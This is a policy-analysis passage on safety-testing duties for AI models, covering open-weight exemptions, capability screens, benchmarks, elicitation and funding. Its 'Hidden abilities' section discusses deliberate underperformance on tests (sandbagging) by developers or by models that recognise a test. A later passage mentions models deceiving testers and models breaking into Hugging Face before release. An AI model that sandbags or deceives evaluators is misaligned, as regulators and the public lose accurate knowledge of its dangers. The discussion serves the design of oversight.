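Supporters of an exemption argue that open models get more scrutiny than closed ones. Anyone with enough hardware can examine the weights, repeat the developer's tests and publish the results, whereas outsiders can study a closed model only as far as its owner allows. This scrutiny is a real advantage, but it begins after release, when a bad result can no longer stop the model from spreading. A developer can get much of the benefit before release by sending the weights to outside evaluators. SB 53 makes this easy, because giving a third party access mainly to evaluate a model does not count as deploying it.

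Another argument is that a duty to test would hold back research, because academics need models whose inner workings they can study, and many cannot afford a safety team. But legislators can exempt research without exempting the publication of models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model already leaves out models used for research before they reach the market. California also plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expects to support AI research and safety testing. If universities could test their models there, they would have less need for an exemption.

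Open models also help competition, because a start-up can build on one without paying a large company for access. A testing duty might lead some developers to keep their models closed, especially since most users of the weights pay them nothing. But thousands of companies may build on the same open model, and one good evaluation before release could serve all of them. Exempting the original developer would leave the testing to smaller companies that know less about the model.

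A developer might also argue that its model adds little risk because similar ones are already available. Moonshot could say this of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, for example. This can be a good reason to release a model after testing it, but the developer needs the test to know whether the model is similar to those already available. If every developer justified its release by pointing to the previous one, small increases in capability could add up to a large increase in what attackers can do.

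California has restricted this defence. SB 53 excludes risks from information that the public can already get in similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. SB 1047 would have been more lenient. It would have ruled out only information from models the bill covered and their derivatives, so a developer could have pointed to a smaller open model that the bill did not cover.

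### Arguments against an exemption

The main argument against exempting open models from testing is that nobody can recall them after release, so a mistake lasts. Defenders of open release reply that most open models are harmless, and that thieves can also copy a closed model's weights. Both points are fair, but they are better arguments against banning open releases than against testing them. Harmless models would pass the test. Theft is a reason to protect closed models better, and outsiders get a closed model's weights only if a theft succeeds.

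Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, which makes the developer's refusal training a weak defence. Safeguards on hosted models fail too, as the government tests of Kimi K3 showed, but a host can fix a weakness for everyone at once. The developer of an open model has to rely much more on what it did before release.

Some developers object to being held responsible for what strangers do with their models. The objection is reasonable when someone else spends $50 million teaching a model new skills, and both the EU and SB 1047 would make that modifier responsible. It is much less convincing when someone removes a model's safeguards, which is cheap and easy to predict. SB 1047 would have required the first developer only to take reasonable care, so that developer would not automatically have been at fault whenever someone misused a modified copy.

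## Duties triggered by measured capability

Small developers mostly avoid testing requirements because lawmakers based the thresholds on compute and revenue. Lawmakers could instead base the duty on what a model does in tests, so that a ten-person laboratory and Google would have to run the same evaluation for models with the same ability. Some rules and proposals already use measured capability, though mostly to decide something other than who must test.

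### Absolute, relative and index-based triggers

An absolute trigger applies when a model reaches a specified dangerous ability, however good other models are. A relative trigger applies when a model comes within some distance of the best models, so the threshold rises as they improve. A law can also use a general score that combines many benchmark results into one number, with a threshold that is either fixed or moves with the leading model.

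| Trigger | Example | As the leading models improve | Dangerous model it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Enough help for a novice to make a known biological weapon | More models meet the standard | One with a danger nobody thought to define |
| Relative | No more than a year behind the best models | Older models drop out | An older or cheaper model that is still dangerous |
| Fixed general score | 155 or more on the Epoch Capabilities Index | More models meet the standard | A narrow model with poor general scores |

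The Epoch Capabilities Index builds on the method of Ho and colleagues. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index can place a model on its scale using any subset of the benchmarks, and Anthropic used a version of it to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set the threshold at 155, these figures would not settle whether the model was above it. The law would have to specify whether it covers only models whose central estimate reaches the threshold or any model whose interval does.

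*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, uses a relative trigger that covers models within one year of the leader on a broad set of benchmarks. They acknowledge that the effect of this one-year limit depends on the pace of progress. The best models improve by about 0.55 points a year on the scale of Ho and colleagues, so the rule would cover any model within 0.55 points of the leader. If progress slowed to 0.1 points a year, the range would shrink to 0.1 points, and some models would drop out without becoming any safer.

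Toner and Fist preferred a moving frontier in their early workshop summary, because governments most needed to learn about models that went beyond known abilities. A moving frontier is better for early warning than for identifying which other developers have reached a known dangerous ability.

### Thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

Absolute thresholds are most common in companies' own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found them in nine of the twelve policies published by December 2025. Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's equivalent covered models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared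 with the tools available in 2021.

The fixed date in OpenAI's threshold matters because if a company compared each new model with whatever was already available, every release would seem to add little to the last. Google DeepMind also avoided this problem by comparing its models with a world without generative AI.

These thresholds mainly determine which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI, for example, committed not to deploy a model with a "High" capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. The company tests the model before applying the threshold, so nobody has to predict the results.

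The law has adopted this approach for developers it already covers. The EU's code of practice calls for them to define measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they define and assess their capability thresholds. In both cases developers set their own tiers or thresholds, so two equally capable models can be treated differently. A small developer below the compute or revenue cutoff doesn't have to set any.

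### High-impact capabilities in the EU

The EU AI Act comes closest to a capability trigger for a testing duty. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but it doesn't specify a margin, how many models count as "most advanced", or which tests to use.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* says the Commission should supplement the compute threshold with benchmarks and indicators of capability. The Service Desk's *Article 51* requires it to do so by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission's guidelines call compute an imperfect proxy and allow for a change of approach, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*.

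Until then, designation is the main way to reach a capable model below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission weighs the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*, which include compute, benchmark results, the ability to learn new tasks, access to tools, the number of users, and the kinds of input and output, such as biological sequences. A model doesn't have to meet any particular criterion, and guidance from the AI Act Service Desk suggests that its autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

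Under the EU AI Act's *Article 90*, the scientific panel can send the Commission a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts that had recently met for the first time. The Commission has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. Either group might notice an unusually capable model before officials do. Under the Act, a provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

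According to the recital, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. Designation at that point would be too late for an open-weight model.

### Having to test to learn whether to test

The main objection to a capability trigger is that it is circular, since someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. The trigger would also reward developers for not checking. A developer that never tested for hacking skills could truthfully say it knew of no duty, while a more careful competitor would find out that it had one.

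This objection is decisive against a law with only one kind of test, but a law with two kinds can avoid it. Every developer above a low compute floor would run a cheap screen, and only those whose models scored high would have to run the full evaluation. Developers above the floor would know they had to run the screen because they know their compute in advance.

Large developers already work in stages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report from an industry body, describes how some of them let models below a basic compute threshold skip assessment, unless the models have specialised abilities. Above it, developers can choose from three kinds of assessment:

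| Assessment | What the tester does | Time or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compares the model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model already judged safe | Days, mostly automated |
| Bottleneck | Tests a skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique | A few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying |
| Threat simulation | Has people attempt much of a realistic but safe version of an attack, with and without the model | Extremely resource-intensive |

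The Forum thinks the quick comparison is often enough for models behind the frontier. A small developer whose model clearly resembles an older, harmless one could therefore finish within days.

### Designing the first screen

A compute floor alone would miss a model that acquired its abilities with little compute, through distillation. The screen should therefore also apply to any model derived from one that scored high. A law could let the thousands of people who make minor changes to open models rely on the original result instead of repeating the screen, if the first developer had tested for such changes.

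Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, have worked out such a screen in detail. Like the study by Erben and colleagues, theirs is part of the Joint Research Centre's series and does not bind the Commission. They propose three steps:

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten possible answers each. A model that scores below 65% needs no further tests.
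2. The developer runs GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and the most difficult level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The pass marks are 40% and 45%.
3. Models that remain take HumanEval, a short programming test, and reduced versions of two tests of longer software and machine-learning tasks. The developer then combines all the results into one score.

To set the weights, Hobbhahn and colleagues used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. They demonstrated it with four of the benchmarks:

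score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30H + 1.98E − 5.25

M, G, H and E are the model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH and HumanEval, each from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, so the formula gives about 0.98 with these rounded weights and 0.99 with the exact ones. The paper used GPT-4o as an illustrative threshold and suggested that a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o1, would have been more realistic by July 2025.

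The published results for 33 models show how the steps would have worked. Nineteen models would have stopped after MMLU-Pro. One or three more would have stopped at the second step, depending on whether a model had to fall short on both tests or only one. Of the 11 or 13 models left for the last step, nine, including GPT-4o, reached the threshold. The early steps would not have stopped any of those nine, but the early benchmarks also count towards the final score, which partly explains this agreement. None of the four benchmarks measures danger directly.

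The screen would cost little. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest excluding or shortening any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Six benchmarks at that limit would cost $6,000 and take 18 days of work, and a weak model would need only the first benchmark. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, so the $6,000 would add less than 1% to that cost.

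*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another study in the series, warns that a model can be dangerous without being generally strong. Vanschoren would add quick checks for manipulation and loss of control to the first stage. Models with high general scores, and any intended for high-risk fields, would then undergo targeted tests on weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers. A model with mediocre general scores and strong hacking skills could still go untested for cyber risks, because those tests come only in the second stage. Adding short biology and cyber benchmarks to the first stage would narrow this gap, and the Frontier Model Forum lists some that developers already use for quick comparisons.

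### An illustrative count of mistakes

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year above the compute floor, and 40 of them are dangerous enough to need a full test. A higher compute threshold would cover 100 of the 1,000 models, including 24 of the 40 dangerous ones. A screen costs $5,000 per model, catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A full test costs $1 million and is always accurate.

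| Rule | Full tests | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models fully tested | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold only | 100 | 16 | 76 | $100 million |
| Screen, then full test | 84 | 4 | 48 | $89 million |
| Lower pass mark: catches 39 of 40, wrongly flags 15% | 183 | 1 | 144 | $188 million |
| Weak screen: catches half, wrongly flags 5% | 68 | 20 | 48 | $73 million |
| Full test for every model | 1,000 | 0 | 960 | $1 billion |

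With a good screen, the two-stage rule misses far fewer dangerous models than the compute threshold and costs slightly less. The saving disappears if the screen wrongly flags more than about 6% of harmless models. Even with a good screen, more than half of the full tests are run on harmless models, because dangerous ones are rare.

The weak screen misses more dangerous models than the compute threshold does. A legislator who distrusted the screen could require a full test for any model that exceeded the compute threshold or scored high on the screen. If the weak screen caught half of the 16 dangerous models below the compute threshold, this combined rule would miss eight and require about 152 full tests. Whether a capability trigger improves on a compute threshold therefore depends on how reliable the screen is, and there are several reasons to doubt its reliability.

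### How hard the tester tries

A model's score depends partly on its prompts, tools and time limit. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on the same software, hacking and research benchmarks.

In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 came 31st out of 33, below several much smaller and older models. This was a failure of elicitation, because the model kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. It scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro and would have stopped at the first step. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored 2.7% on the same test, where guessing would give about 10%, so something similar probably happened. A test designed for ordinary chatbots gave some of its worst scores to a new kind of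 model, which is the kind of advance that is most important for a screen to catch.

Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was only a demonstration. In a real scheme, they would have the regulator specify the prompts, the number of runs and the tools, and perhaps supply the software. If the regulator got substantially better results with the developer's stated methods, the regulator's results would count. A standard set-up is enough for the first stage, which only has to compare models.

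A full test needs worst-case methods like those Casper and colleagues call for. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends leaving a margin for techniques that outsiders may discover after release.

### Hidden abilities

A developer could try to avoid a full test by training its model to do badly on the screening test or by making little effort to elicit the model's abilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues think reputation would discourage this, since customers also look at benchmark scores. They propose prohibiting training on the test questions, using statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch cheating, and possibly keeping some questions secret.

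Reputation is a reasonable deterrent against deliberately low scores on general benchmarks, but a much weaker one on tests of dangerous skills, because few customers would reject a coding assistant for knowing too little about pathogens. Secret test questions are therefore more useful for dangerous skills than for general benchmarks, and a public body would have to hold them.

The model may also underperform on a test even if its developer does nothing to cause it. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum thought this did not yet appear to be a significant risk. That judgement is now out of date, because models have become better at telling a test from real use, and multiple-choice exams are especially easy to recognise.

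The Forum suggests that an unexpectedly low score may justify more testing, because it can indicate a faulty set-up or deliberate underperformance. A regulator could compare each model's score with those of recent models that used similar compute, and examine any that fell far short. This would have caught the faulty result for DeepSeek-R1, but it would also put some honest developers through extra tests because their training had gone badly.

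### Benchmarks that stop working

Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated once the three best models score within one percentage point of its maximum. They thought HumanEval might already have stopped distinguishing between the leading models by May 2025, and expected MMLU-Pro to do the same soon.

A relative trigger stops working when a benchmark saturates, because nobody can measure how far a model is behind the leaders if all the models have nearly full marks. A fixed pass mark can still separate weak models from strong ones if it is well below the maximum. But as ordinary models improve, more of them pass it, and more developers have to go on to the full test.

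Absolute thresholds have a related problem. Companies often justify a release by showing that a model cannot do something dangerous, but the forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that tests hard enough to show this are becoming scarce. It suggests measuring models on unsolved problems, which are harder to exhaust. That might work for mathematics, but an evaluator can't safely ask a model to invent a new pathogen. When no test can rule out a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to assume that the model has it and judge the model's safeguards.

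Tests of specific dangers are also uneven. Vanschoren considers cyber benchmarks fairly mature but those for manipulation and loss of control to be at an early stage. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) describes a review of about 110 studies that found important shortcomings in AI benchmarks generally. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected. These are good reasons to use a screen only to decide which models get further testing, and never to declare a model safe.

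### Narrow models

A model that designs proteins can't take a test written in English, so a general capability score can't be used to judge whether it is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues exclude such models from their definition of frontier AI, but suggest that a law could set several thresholds, one for general ability and the others for particular dangers. Meeting any one of them would be enough to trigger the duties.

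Narrow models need a separate condition for deciding which ones to screen. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which may deserve a closer look even below a developer's usual compute threshold. A legislator could use the same condition, much as the 2023 executive order set a lower compute threshold for biological models. A biologist would then have to design the screen, because no common benchmark covers everything such a model might do.

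Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but it does not solve this problem in the EU, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

### Uncertainty before training ends

Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much compute a model will use but can only forecast its capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some companies track a model's benchmark scores and how well it predicts scientific text during training. A sudden departure from the usual pattern can prompt an early investigation. But the Forum calls the science of such predictions nascent, and a small developer training its first large model has no earlier runs to compare with.

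For misuse by the public, screening the finished model before release is enough. This delays release by a few days, or perhaps a few weeks if the model scores high. The company can plan for the delay because it knows from its compute that the model will be screened.

The Forum points out that a model able to act autonomously or deceive its testers could also cause harm before anyone deploys it, and that a sophisticated attacker could steal the weights during training. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still under internal testing. Capability triggers therefore can't replace the early notice that a compute threshold gives. A developer planning an unusually large training run should notify the regulator before it starts and screen intermediate versions of the model during training.

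### A definition that a public body keeps up to date

Any list of benchmarks and thresholds will soon be out of date. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that an expert group review the benchmarks, thresholds and testing instructions every six months. The EU's procedure is poorly suited to that pace because the Parliament and the Council can have up to six months to object to a delegated act, so each update might take effect just as the next one was due. It would be faster to set the principle in law and let the Commission's AI Office revise the tests through guidance.

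In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation proposed that the US Congress have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that helped test Kimi K3, define frontier models based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. CAISI would consult the private sector and create a process for regularly updating the definition. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would instead use California's compute threshold.

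A single federal definition could keep the states' rules from diverging, and CAISI already has experience testing models. However, Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI has far fewer resources than the UK AI Security Institute, which has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. A definition that depends on current test results would need steady funding, or it would become as outdated as a fixed compute threshold.

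The proposal also has two aims that may conflict. The Center for Data Innovation wants the definition to be based on dangerous capabilities but also to cover relatively few models. If two hundred models can help someone attack a hospital's network, a definition based on that ability has to cover all two hundred. Keeping the category small would require a trigger based on how models compare with one another, which would exempt most of them. Congress should make that choice, because it is a decision about how much risk to accept. CAISI could then choose and update the tests.

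Frequent changes also make it harder for developers to plan. A regulator could announce each new version several months ahead and let a developer use the version in force when it started its main training run. This arrangement would need an exception for newly discovered dangers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that officials with technical knowledge could quickly exempt models that a threshold had clearly caught by mistake.

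### Who runs the first screen, and who pays

The developer could run most of the first screen itself with official software. This is the cheapest arrangement, and it works for general benchmarks because anyone with access to the finished model can repeat the test. The regulator would check a sample and keep the secret questions on dangerous skills for itself.

A public body could instead run the whole screen, so that every model is tested with the same set-up and start-ups don't have to hire an evaluator. Staffing would limit how much it could do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that called the AI Office's projected staff inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Automated benchmarks need few people, so officials could screen many models if they left most of the full evaluations to others.

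There are too few outside evaluators to examine every model. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to assess the safety of frontier AI. Vanschoren suggests shared testing infrastructure and open-source benchmarks, which would reduce each developer's work and leave these specialists free to examine the models that score high.

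If small developers hired and paid their own evaluators, the evaluators would have a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list insurers, regulator-run funds, and industry-wide levies as other possible sources of money, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

A levy seems affordable under the invented figures from the earlier example. Screening 1,000 models at $5,000 each would cost $5 million, less than a tenth of the UK institute's annual budget. If 30 of the 84 models that scored high came from small developers, their full tests would cost another $30 million. If ten large companies split the $35 million total equally, each would pay $3.5 million. That is 0.7% of revenue for a company with $500 million, the minimum for a large frontier developer in California.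 Small developers would mainly face a delay, which would last a few days for a harmless model.
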